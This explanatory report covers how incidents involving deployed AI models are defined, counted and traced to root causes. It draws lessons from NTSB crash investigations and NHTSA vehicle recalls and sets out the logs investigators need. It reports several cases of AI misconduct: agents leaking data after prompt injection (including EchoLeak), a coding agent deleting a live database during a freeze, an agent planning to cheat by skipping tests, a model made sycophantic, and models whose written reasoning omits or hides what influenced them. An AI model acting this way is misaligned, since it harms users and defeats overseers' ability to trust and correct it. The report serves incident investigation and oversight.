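# Investigating Incidents and Tracing Defects in Deployed General-Purpose AI Models

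## What counts as an incident, and where a fault can lie

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many different products. When one of those products harms someone, or nearly does, somebody has to establish what happened, which part of the system caused it, who must be told and what has to change. Air-crash investigators and vehicle-safety authorities have done similar work for decades, but the practice is new in AI and its terms are not yet settled. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, still called "AI incident" an "emerging term".

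Many failures are ordinary. CX Foundation (2026) reported in July that an AI support agent at the retailer Who Gives A Crap had misinformed a customer. The company took the agent offline and found and fixed the root cause. When the report came out, it was still deciding what part AI should play in its customer support.

### The layers of a deployed system

Isolating a root cause is harder than it sounds, because a support assistant is several things stacked together. Suppose a heater manufacturer's assistant tells a customer that it is fine to open the casing while the heater is plugged in. The cause could sit in any of these layers:

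| Layer | What it is | How it could produce the bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text the model learned from | Forum posts recommending the shortcut outnumbered the warnings |
| Reward signals | Scores that steer later training towards preferred answers | Raters liked agreeable answers, and this customer hoped to hear "yes" |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds | A later round of training weakened a caution the model used to give |
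| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's input | An instruction never to send customers to a technician |
| Scaffolding | The code that feeds the model its inputs and connects it to tools | The code cut the manual off before the safety page |
| Tools | Outside services the model can call, such as a search or a database | The manual lookup failed, so the model answered without it |
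| Serving stack | The hardware and software that run the model and return its outputs | A bug in the step that picks each word let an improbable one through |
| User input | Whatever the customer typed, pasted or uploaded | The customer gave the wrong product number |

The developer, which trains the model, usually controls the first three. The deployer, which uses the model in its own product, usually writes the system prompt and much of the scaffolding.

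*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes most of these layers in its framework (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through tools). It separates system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, from contextual factors such as the task, the tools and the information available. Closest to the harm are "cognitive errors", where the agent misreads, misjudges or mishandles something. These errors arise from the system and its context, so investigators who find that "the model misunderstood the question" usually still need to find out why. In one of the paper's examples, a support agent looks up each customer's order history through an API, an interface for requests between programs. The agent falls back on generic advice when a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, a problem that retraining the model would not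 fix.

The faults behind real incidents occur at different layers. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone had modified its system prompt. They also cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In a more trivial case, reported in the AI Incident Database, the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths' phone assistant, Olive, told a caller who had given a date of birth that its mother was born in the same year. Woolworths responded by cutting back Olive's scripted banter, which suggests that the fault lay in a script and not in the model.

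Faults can also lie in the connections between components. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bug hunt at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, which was a staged test rather than public use. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model, paired with a separate filter called WildGuard. While processing their reports, the organisers found that they had connected the two more permissively than they had intended. When the filter caught a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal, which would have been certain to hold. Many of the reported weaknesses resulted directly or indirectly from this arrangement, which the participants could not see.

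### Incident, near miss, defect, root cause

An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. A defect is a lasting property of a model or system that makes a kind of failure more likely across many uses. A product can have a defect for months without an incident. Some incidents involve no defect at all, such as when a fraudster uses a voice generator that works exactly as designed. Much of the literature on reporting uses the broader word "flaw", which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

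A root cause is a cause whose removal would prevent the failure from recurring, as distinct from the last event before the harm. A failure may well have more than one. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions (a "prompt injection"). Better input screening or blocking the page might have prevented this. Whether an investigator calls the weak screening or the unblocked page *the* root cause often depends on who can fix it.

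People disagree most about the word "incident". The OECD uses it only for harm that has occurred. Under the definition in Perset and Aranda, one or more AI systems must have directly or indirectly led to injury or damage to health (including mental health), disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is a "hazard", a category that includes near misses.

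The AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020, uses a broader definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which contains its current rules, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Implicated" means roughly that the same harm would probably not have happened without the system, whether or not anyone has proved a technical defect. An allegation is enough, so a claim like the one in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) can qualify before any court has ruled on it, provided the record marks it as a claim.

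An event counts as a "near harm" only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. It is a near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

The heater example shows where the two definitions differ. If the customer opens the casing and gets a shock, it is an incident under both. If a neighbour unplugs the heater just in time, it is a hazard under the OECD's definition but an incident under the database's. If the customer knows better and ignores the advice, the database's editors would normally treat the case as a product error or file it under "issues", their category for harm that has yet to occur or come to light.

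Practice is looser than either definition. The OECD record *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns* (2026) classes a study of chatbots' medical advice as an incident, with a justification labelled as AI-generated. Atherton and McGregor would usually file such a study as an issue, because it reports a pattern rather than a particular event. Public sources often leave the classification unclear. Of 100 early records that the AI Incident Database classified, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Legislators have mostly avoided the general term. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and the state laws of California and New York define only narrower, more serious categories.

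### Why one bad output does not prove a defect

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the serving software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a safe answer most of the time and a dangerous one occasionally. If an assistant answers dangerously once in 1,000 times and handles 10,000 such questions a day, it would give about ten dangerous answers daily without anything having changed. A customer's screenshot of one of those answers would look the same if a new fault had raised the rate to one in five.

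One good answer on a rerun also doesn't rule out a fault. If a fault shows up in 5% of runs, twenty reruns will all come out clean about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

McGregor and colleagues met this problem repeatedly at DEF CON, where 495 participants filed 200 reports. The most common reason for rejecting a report was that it showed one more example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw. A single prompt that gets past a filter may point to a general weakness, or it may be the one success among many attempts. The organisers could tell the difference better than most because they logged every prompt and output, so participants could not submit only the prompts that made the model fail. They ended up paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a general failure.

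In two cases, lawyers filed court briefs containing precedents that a chatbot had invented. These errors could have been the expected result of a known failure rate or a sign of a deeper problem. The distinction matters for the remedy, but even a known failure rate can be unacceptable for a given use. The words "more likely" in the definition of a defect require a comparison with an earlier version, the same system without the suspected part, or what the developer has told users to expect. At DEF CON, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. Its published documentation could be read as supporting that use, so the organisers changed the documentation to rule it out. They did not change the model, but the new text would at least have warned lawyers who read it.

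### One incident or thousands

Suppose the heater company's faulty system prompt ran for a week. Four thousand customers received the bad advice, and thirty got a shock. That could count as one incident, thirty, or several thousand if exposure alone is a near harm.

Editors of the AI Incident Database had to decide early on how to count repeated harms from the same system. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a facial-recognition system at a checkpoint that misidentifies many people. Editors could not keep up if they had to create a separate record for each person by hand. The paper therefore introduces the "variant", a further incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms, which is numbered under the first. Atherton and McGregor keep this rule but let editors open a new record where merging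 would hide different actors, places or responses. The OECD instead allows a "series of events" to form one incident, partly so that many small harms can add up to a serious one.

Under the variant rule, an editor has to know that two failures share a cause before filing them together, but that is what an investigation is supposed to find out. When the system or mechanism is uncertain, Atherton and McGregor recommend the weaker label "related incident", so the count depends partly on how much someone has already investigated. Sidhu and colleagues list this counting problem as open, including how to count harm from one model spread over many separate deployments. The problem matters in practice wherever a reporting duty depends on the severity of an incident.

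### What public catalogues hold

Several public catalogues of AI incidents overlap. The AI Incident Database attaches press articles, court filings and other public reports to each incident. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify those same reports, so it has the same gaps. The OECD's monitor draws on news articles, and *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes plans to add direct submissions and court rulings.

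The most careful recent attempt on agents is the work of Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates down to 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each has a source and a supporting quotation. They also separate realised harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze: realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, with no customer harm on record: a demonstration. (Their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose.)

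In 336 of the records, a generative system's agent took the action itself. Of these, 81 involved realised harm, or 24%. It is tempting to read that as "a quarter of agent failures hurt someone". Sorting the records by how each event became public shows why that is wrong:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 56 | 44 |
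| Failure with no attacker involved | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Nearly three quarters of the records come from people who found or demonstrated a weakness, and almost none of those involve a victim. If researchers had published twice as many such findings, with victims equally rare, the share of all records that involve a victim would have fallen to about 15% with no change in the actual danger. Excluding the largest source, a security research website, raises that share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest raises it to 40%. The registry also counts an attack campaign as one record, however many victims it had.

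The catalogues cannot give a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, because they record only a selection of failures and do not count uses. Atherton and McGregor warn that rich countries, prominent companies and English-language coverage are probably overrepresented, while harms inside private organisations go unrecorded. A company may have many records simply because it has many products or a good disclosure programme.

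The organisations with the most information about incidents also have a reason not to share it. McGregor (2026), the database's founder, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company that records in detail how its AI harmed people may be creating evidence for future lawsuits against it. Many companies do keep complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes under a less legally risky label.

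Public incident records contain little information that helps trace causes. For 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources don't report how any safeguards performed. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most either have a field only for the model's name or leave further details to free text. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the location and the route of access, such as a website, an API or another company's product. A brand name is not enough, because a product can keep its name for years while the underlying model changes.

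## How crash investigators and recall authorities trace a fault

Air-crash investigators and vehicle-safety authorities can usually tell which product failed, because an aircraft has registration marks and a car has a 17-character identification number. In the United States, two federal bodies do most of the investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) usually starts from one accident and looks for its cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly uses thousands of complaints to find a defect that many cars share.

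### An NTSB investigation, step by step

In *The Investigative Process*, the NTSB describes a sequence that runs from notification to safety recommendations, though the phases overlap. For example, investigators may return to the manufacturer with new questions after examining engine data. The board tries to finish within 12 to 24 months. It investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 accidents in other kinds of transport.

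The aircraft's operator must make the first report, and do so immediately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines an accident as an event between boarding and leaving the aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. An injury counts as serious if, for example, it requires more than 48 hours in hospital. Operators must also report certain events in which nobody was hurt, including an in-flight fire, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays and an airliner landing on a taxiway. An aviation "incident" is anything short of an accident that affects or could affect safety, so it includes near misses that the OECD would call hazards if an AI system were involved. The operator does not need to know the cause, or whether the aircraft had a defect, before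 reporting.

The same rules require the operator to preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recorders, and the maintenance records until the board takes custody of them or releases them. The operator must also keep internal memoranda about the event. Before the board arrives, people may move wreckage only to free the injured or trapped, to prevent further damage, or to protect the public. Where possible, they must photograph or sketch its position first.

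After a major accident, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a "go team", which typically spends four to ten days at the site, according to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024). Each investigator leads a group on one subject, such as structures, weather or human performance. The recorder specialists work at headquarters in Washington.

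Most members of these groups do not work for the board. It has about 400 employees, who cannot know every aircraft as well as its maker does, so it admits outside organisations as "parties". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, is a party by law. The board chooses the others, usually including the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. Participants sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which contains the terms. Parties take direction from NTSB staff and may not withhold relevant information. Lawyers and insurers' representatives may not take part. Group members sign the field notes before they leave, and anyone who still disagrees writes the objection into them. Members may not share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation without permission.

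Parties to an NTSB investigation help establish the facts, but only the board's staff analyse them. A manufacturer can submit its own proposed findings, which go into the public file, as the NTSB explains in *The Party System*.

The system gives a manufacturer early information for repairs, but it also involves the company with the most to lose in the investigation. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. That June a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished information from the investigation and suggested possible causes. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) announced that Boeing would remain a party but would lose access to the information the board was producing and have to answer subpoenas. The board could not fine the company. ABC News's *US sanctions Boeing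 for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* suggested that the board may have kept Boeing as a party because it needed the expertise of Boeing's staff.

Staff next reconstruct the sequence of events and draft a report. In major cases the board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the "probable cause". This can be many steps removed from the last event before the accident. The NTSB announced in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that the probable cause of the blowout was Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately, which disciplining one mechanic would not have fixed. Boeing had portrayed the inquiry as a search for the person who did the work.

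### Independence without the power to order

The NTSB is separate from the Department of Transportation and the FAA, so it can find fault with the regulator. It did so after a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that the board blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from planes, and for failing to act on data and on earlier recommendations.

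The board does not assign legal liability either, and it leaves crimes to the police and the FBI. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a board accident report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* distinguishes the board's report, which contains the probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. A victim's lawyer can therefore use the facts in those reports but has to prove the cause independently.

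This only partly solves the problem McGregor raised about AI companies, that a careful record of harm can be used as evidence against whoever keeps it. The law protects the board's conclusions but not airlines' maintenance logs, which they keep and hand over because they are required to.

The NTSB can require very little at the end of an investigation. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it tells recipients, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment". The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the answers, then labels each one acceptable or unacceptable.

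Safety recommendations are sometimes enough to get a fault fixed. In September 2022 a de Havilland Otter seaplane crashed in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal stabiliser, which let a nut unscrew in flight. The manufacturer changed its manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or dismantle the mechanism, and clarified the assembly instructions. *Safety Recommendations*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), recounts that the board closed three recommendations as satisfied in April 2026. Closing a recommendation usually takes several years. In 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations and closed 67 as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, though many of the closed ones dated from earlier years.

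The follow-up to the Washington collision has gone less smoothly. In September 2026 the board called the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable. One dispute is over a cockpit system that displays nearby aircraft, which the FAA had not agreed to make mandatory. According to the board's chair, the system could have warned the airline pilots 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. "Unacceptable" can mean that the FAA disagrees, that it offers an alternative the board finds inadequate or that it is too slow, so the rating is the board's opinion and doesn't prove the FAA wrong. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined recommendations to the FAA since 2000 and found that nearly a quarter had either closed as unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash.

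International rules generally require a final report on an air accident within a year. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) quotes an airline-industry safety director who says that agencies publish one for only about half of the accidents they investigate under those rules. The usual explanation is a shortage of qualified staff, although some governments also consider a case too sensitive to publish.

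### A vehicle recall, step by step

A recall usually begins with many weak signals. NHTSA received 75,267 consumer complaints in 2019, according to *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Manufacturers also send "early warning" data, mostly every quarter, covering complaints, warranty claims, reports from dealers, and claims of death, injury and property damage. They also report how many vehicles of each model they have built. NHTSA can use those counts to calculate a failure rate from the complaints, which is not possible with the public catalogues of AI incidents.

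Staff then place a suspected defect on a grid of severity against frequency. In NHTSA's generic version, a fault that could kill without warning reaches the red zone at the second of five frequency levels. An equally deadly fault that a typical driver would notice first, perhaps from a warning light or odd noise, reaches the red zone only at the fourth level. Staff count incidents together only if they appear to involve the same or a similar part, failing in a similar way under similar conditions. Although they have no parts to examine, editors of the AI Incident Database make a comparable judgement when they group variants.

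If the evidence is strong enough, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the manufacturer detailed questions. It may then begin an engineering analysis, in which it runs laboratory tests and sends questions to competing manufacturers. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the preliminary evaluation and 18 months for the engineering analysis. The agency can then ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, order one.

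In 2019 NHTSA handled 966 recalls and only 88 formal investigations, because companies often act after informal discussions or on their own findings. They have a legal reason to act, since a manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, that the defect existed. A manufacturer that doesn't look for defects therefore risks missing the deadline. The report has to describe the defect, the danger, the affected vehicles and the proposed remedy.

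Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can compel a repair. But it also writes the safety standards and supervises the industry, so it is less able to judge its own past decisions independently.

To find the affected cars, the manufacturer next matches their identification numbers with state registration records. It writes to the owners within 60 days of its report, offering a free repair. If parts are not ready, it writes again when they are. Anyone can check a car for recalls by its identification number or licence plate, and recalls do not expire.

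Even so, about a third of recalled vehicles go unrepaired. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) puts the average completion rate at 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. The rate is generally around 87% for cars up to three years old, but it is lower for older cars, which change hands and whose owners visit dealers less. One manufacturer found that around 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its letters. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners said inconvenience was their main reason for not getting a repair. NHTSA can't force owners to get recall repairs, whereas Germany withdraws the registration of cars whose owners don't comply.

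### When the faulty part is software

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a prototype on a public road, with an employee at the wheel to take over if needed. Investigating the crash required little of the physical reconstruction that an aircraft crash does. The NTSB needed a log of how the software had interpreted its sensor data, and Uber's system had kept one.

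The log showed that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movement and so failed to predict her path. When it recognised an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back its response for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking for when Uber's own system was driving.

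In its 2019 report, the board nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and traced them to a weak safety culture. Some readers will find that order odd, since the software would have had the same fault with any operator. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software and told the board that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This result supports the diagnosis of the software fault, but only Uber could run the test.

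The main issue in the Cruise crash was what the company told the authorities. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi from Cruise's commercial service in the city. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) while she was trapped underneath.

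NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Cruise's first written report described the collision but left out the dragging, although employees already knew about it. Staff had played video of the crash in meetings with officials, but connection problems interfered and they did not point out the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The omission also mattered for diagnosis, because a reader of the first report would have seen a car with little time to react to another driver's crash and would have had no reason to look for a fault in what it did after stopping.

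In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software that controls how the vehicles respond after a collision. Cruise ran the fleet itself, so no owner had to bring in a car.

Remote updates remove much of the inconvenience that keeps ordinary recalls incomplete, but they can make it unclear whether a fix counts as a recall. In 2021, while NHTSA was investigating Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes, Tesla sent out an update that helped the driver-assistance system detect emergency vehicles' lights at night. Tesla did not file a recall notice, and NHTSA wrote to ask why, pointing out that a company must file one even when it fixes a safety defect by remote update. Without a notice, regulators and owners may never learn about the defect.

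In December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars and sent them an update meant to keep drivers attentive while Autopilot steered. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because updated cars were still crashing. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. It is easier to be sure that a particular car has been repaired when a mechanic replaces a faulty part.

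Waymo fixed the fault behind its first recall before it filed the recall. In December 2023, two of its driverless taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software mispredicted where the pickup would go. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by mid-January 2024 and filed the recall, for 444 vehicles, in February.

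### Five conditions

Both regimes rely on conditions that aircraft and car makers have traditionally met without much effort:

1. The product stays the same. Investigators can examine another car of the same model and year to learn about the one that crashed, and complaints made months apart can concern the same part. Examining a Waymo taxi in February 2024 would have revealed little about the December collisions unless the company had kept the old software.

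2. Evidence survives. Metal keeps its fractures, and operators must leave wreckage alone. Software leaves only the traces that its designers chose to record, and a regulator may need to know that a recording exists before it can ask for it.

3. Someone can list the affected units. An identification number tells a manufacturer which cars to repair and lets NHTSA calculate how many remain. The completion rates show that a list doesn't guarantee repairs, but without one nobody would know how many were missing.

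4. Investigators can trace components. Once they knew which ring was missing from the seaplane, the manufacturer could warn every operator of that model. Tracing gets harder when many companies buy the same part, as with Takata's airbags. Even in ordinary recalls that span several models, manufacturers report only a combined completion rate, so NHTSA can't easily see which models lag behind.

5. The maker does not choose the investigators. Boeing could break the NTSB's rules but could not replace its staff. Cruise, by contrast, hired a law firm and an engineering consultancy to examine its 2023 crash. Their published findings were harsh about its leadership and identified the software error, so investigators whom a company picks can do honest work. But Cruise decided whom to hire and what to ask them, at a time when it badly needed to regain regulators' trust.

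## The records an investigation needs

The NTSB could reconstruct the Uber crash to a tenth of a second because the car's software had stored how it classified what it detected. A general-purpose model keeps no such record on its own, because answering a request does not change its weights. The details of a request are lost unless the developer or deployer saves them.

### Linking causes to records

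The framework of Ezell and colleagues is useful because it links each suspected cause to records that could test it. They drew on methods like aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of a crash into levels, from a pilot's unsafe act up to the airline's organisation. They list contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available) and four kinds of system factor (training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding). They sort cognitive errors by whether the agent failed at observing, understanding, deciding or acting. These categories describe observable behaviour and do not imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

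Investigators need three kinds of information to test these factors. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including filters. System documentation and access include design documents, change logs and a way to run the same version again. Tool information covers the tools the agent had and their versions, permissions and errors. Documentation helps mainly with system factors and tool information with contextual ones, but the model's written reasoning and actions bear on all three types of factor. The activity logs that record them are therefore the most useful records, but also the most likely to contain private data. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting the version, the harmless settings and a redacted log in the incident report, and keeping the complete logs for investigators who ask.

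Their worked case is EchoLeak, the 2025 demonstration in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The email contained hidden instructions, and the user did not have to do anything for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories describe the attack but not why Copilot complied, so Ezell and colleagues could only list candidate factors. With the right records, an investigator could test each one:

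| Possible factor | Record to check | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: the input filter missed the hidden instructions | The filter's log and change log | The filter passed the email as safe | The filter flagged the email, but another component ignored the flag |
| System: no working check on what Copilot sent out | Output log and scaffolding code | No check ran, or the check let private data through | The check blocked the reply, and the data left by another route |
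| Context: a hostile email reached the model | The full input to the model | The hidden instructions appear in it | They do not appear |
| Context: Copilot had more access than the task needed | Tool permissions and tool calls | It opened files unrelated to the user's request | It opened only relevant files |
| Cognitive: Copilot treated the email's commands as the user's | Written reasoning | The reasoning attributes them to the user | The reasoning attributes them to an email |
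| Cognitive: Copilot followed commands it had identified as untrusted | Written reasoning and later actions | The reasoning notes the source, and Copilot complies anyway | The reasoning never notes the source (weak evidence) |

Several of these could be true at once. Investigators also need the change log for Microsoft's fix. If the fix only made the filter catch emails like the researchers', the next attacker could still exploit any excessive access.

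The aviation system also covers supervision and management, which this framework does not, and the NTSB found the probable cause of the door-plug blowout at that level. Investigating that level in an AI case requires records that transcripts don't contain. Sidhu and colleagues list some of them: design changes after release, documented safeguards, the assumptions behind risk assessments, and how a decision was supposed to be approved.

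### What to keep from one request

Rerunning a single request faithfully takes more information than most people would think to save:

| Item | What to keep | What a public report usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The identifier of the exact snapshot, a fixed and dated version | A brand name |
| System prompt | The full text in force at the time | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
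| Sampling settings | The temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely words, and the random seed | Nothing |
| Full context | Everything the model received, including earlier messages, retrieved documents and stored memories | A screenshot of a few messages |
| Tool calls and results | Each call, the reply and any error code | Little or nothing |
| Timestamps | The time of each step, with a session identifier | A date |
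| Serving configuration | The software version, hardware and filters in use | Nothing |

Ezell and colleagues find the same gaps in the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Investigators can use such databases to sort incidents by sector or type of harm, but can seldom use them to determine whether a bad system prompt or a bad tool caused an incident.

It is easy to record the full context incorrectly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on reporting security incidents that involve agents, defines the full context as all the tokens (fragments of text) available to the model, and asks for the origin of any outside data among them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the passages that entered the context rather than the library the agent could have searched. For the heater assistant, a saved copy of the whole manual would mislead investigators, because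 the scaffolding had cut the manual off before the safety page.

Ezell and colleagues want a record of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, because a log may show that a shopping agent pressed "buy" but not what was in the basket.

Even the version takes several entries to record. A sample record in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) has separate entries for the coding product (Cursor 3.5.33), the agent inside it (cursor-agent 1.0) and the model (Claude Opus 4.8), any of which could change while the others stayed the same. A model's name in a log also doesn't prove that the model gave the answer. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the EU's AI Act points towards a need for "model version attestation", meaning proof of which version ran, but does not define a way to provide it.

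### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and it can reveal things that no other log would. Ezell and colleagues recount that during an evaluation, not public use, an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code, which is the kind of evidence that gives an investigator a very good lead.

When the reasoning doesn't mention something, that proves much less. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint had probably changed the result. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to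 89.9% across models, and it was only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given that answer before.

These numbers depend on how the cases are classified. A second method gave 82.6% overall for the same cases. Young notes that the hints were more explicit than those in earlier work, which may have raised the rate, so a subtler influence in a real product could go unmentioned more often.

Keeping the reasoning is still far better than keeping only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to sort 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither mentioned it. A customer's screenshot normally shows only the visible answer, so someone with only that record would have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

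The most relevant test for prompt injection is in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026). It gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political ones, and checked whether their reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. The same text arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When the answer followed the preference, all 15 models recorded that decision less often if the text had come through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in only seven models and widened it in four.

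These figures can't be applied directly to EchoLeak, because the experiments used preferences rather than hostile commands and the experimenters had written the tool call in advance. But they suggest that the model's reasoning is least informative about the route an injected email takes. An investigator should trust the last two rows of the EchoLeak table least, since they rely on that reasoning.

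Reasoning can also mislead by mentioning a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may refer to a hint while checking an answer that the hint did not influence. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, in which case some of the omission rates above would overstate how unfaithful the reasoning is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that reasoning also left out important parts of a model's decision in tests without planted hints. A cause mentioned in the reasoning is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it means changing the suspected input and running the model again.

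This kind of evidence may also get worse. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour, so a developer's training choices could make the record unreliable long before anyone needs it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of a study based partly on 25 expert interviews, warns of designs that reason in internal states instead of readable text. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

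### How long to keep it

Ezell and colleagues ask companies to keep complete logs for an initial period, and to extend that period if an investigation needs the logs. They ask for longer storage where incidents would be more likely or more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions.

The initial period is now usually about a month. The periods below come from OpenAI's developer documentation and three Anthropic help pages: *How long do you store my organization's data?*, its consumer counterpart *How long do you store my data?*, and *Covered Models*.

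| Data | How long the developer keeps it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, stored conversations | Until deleted |
| Anthropic API, default | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days |
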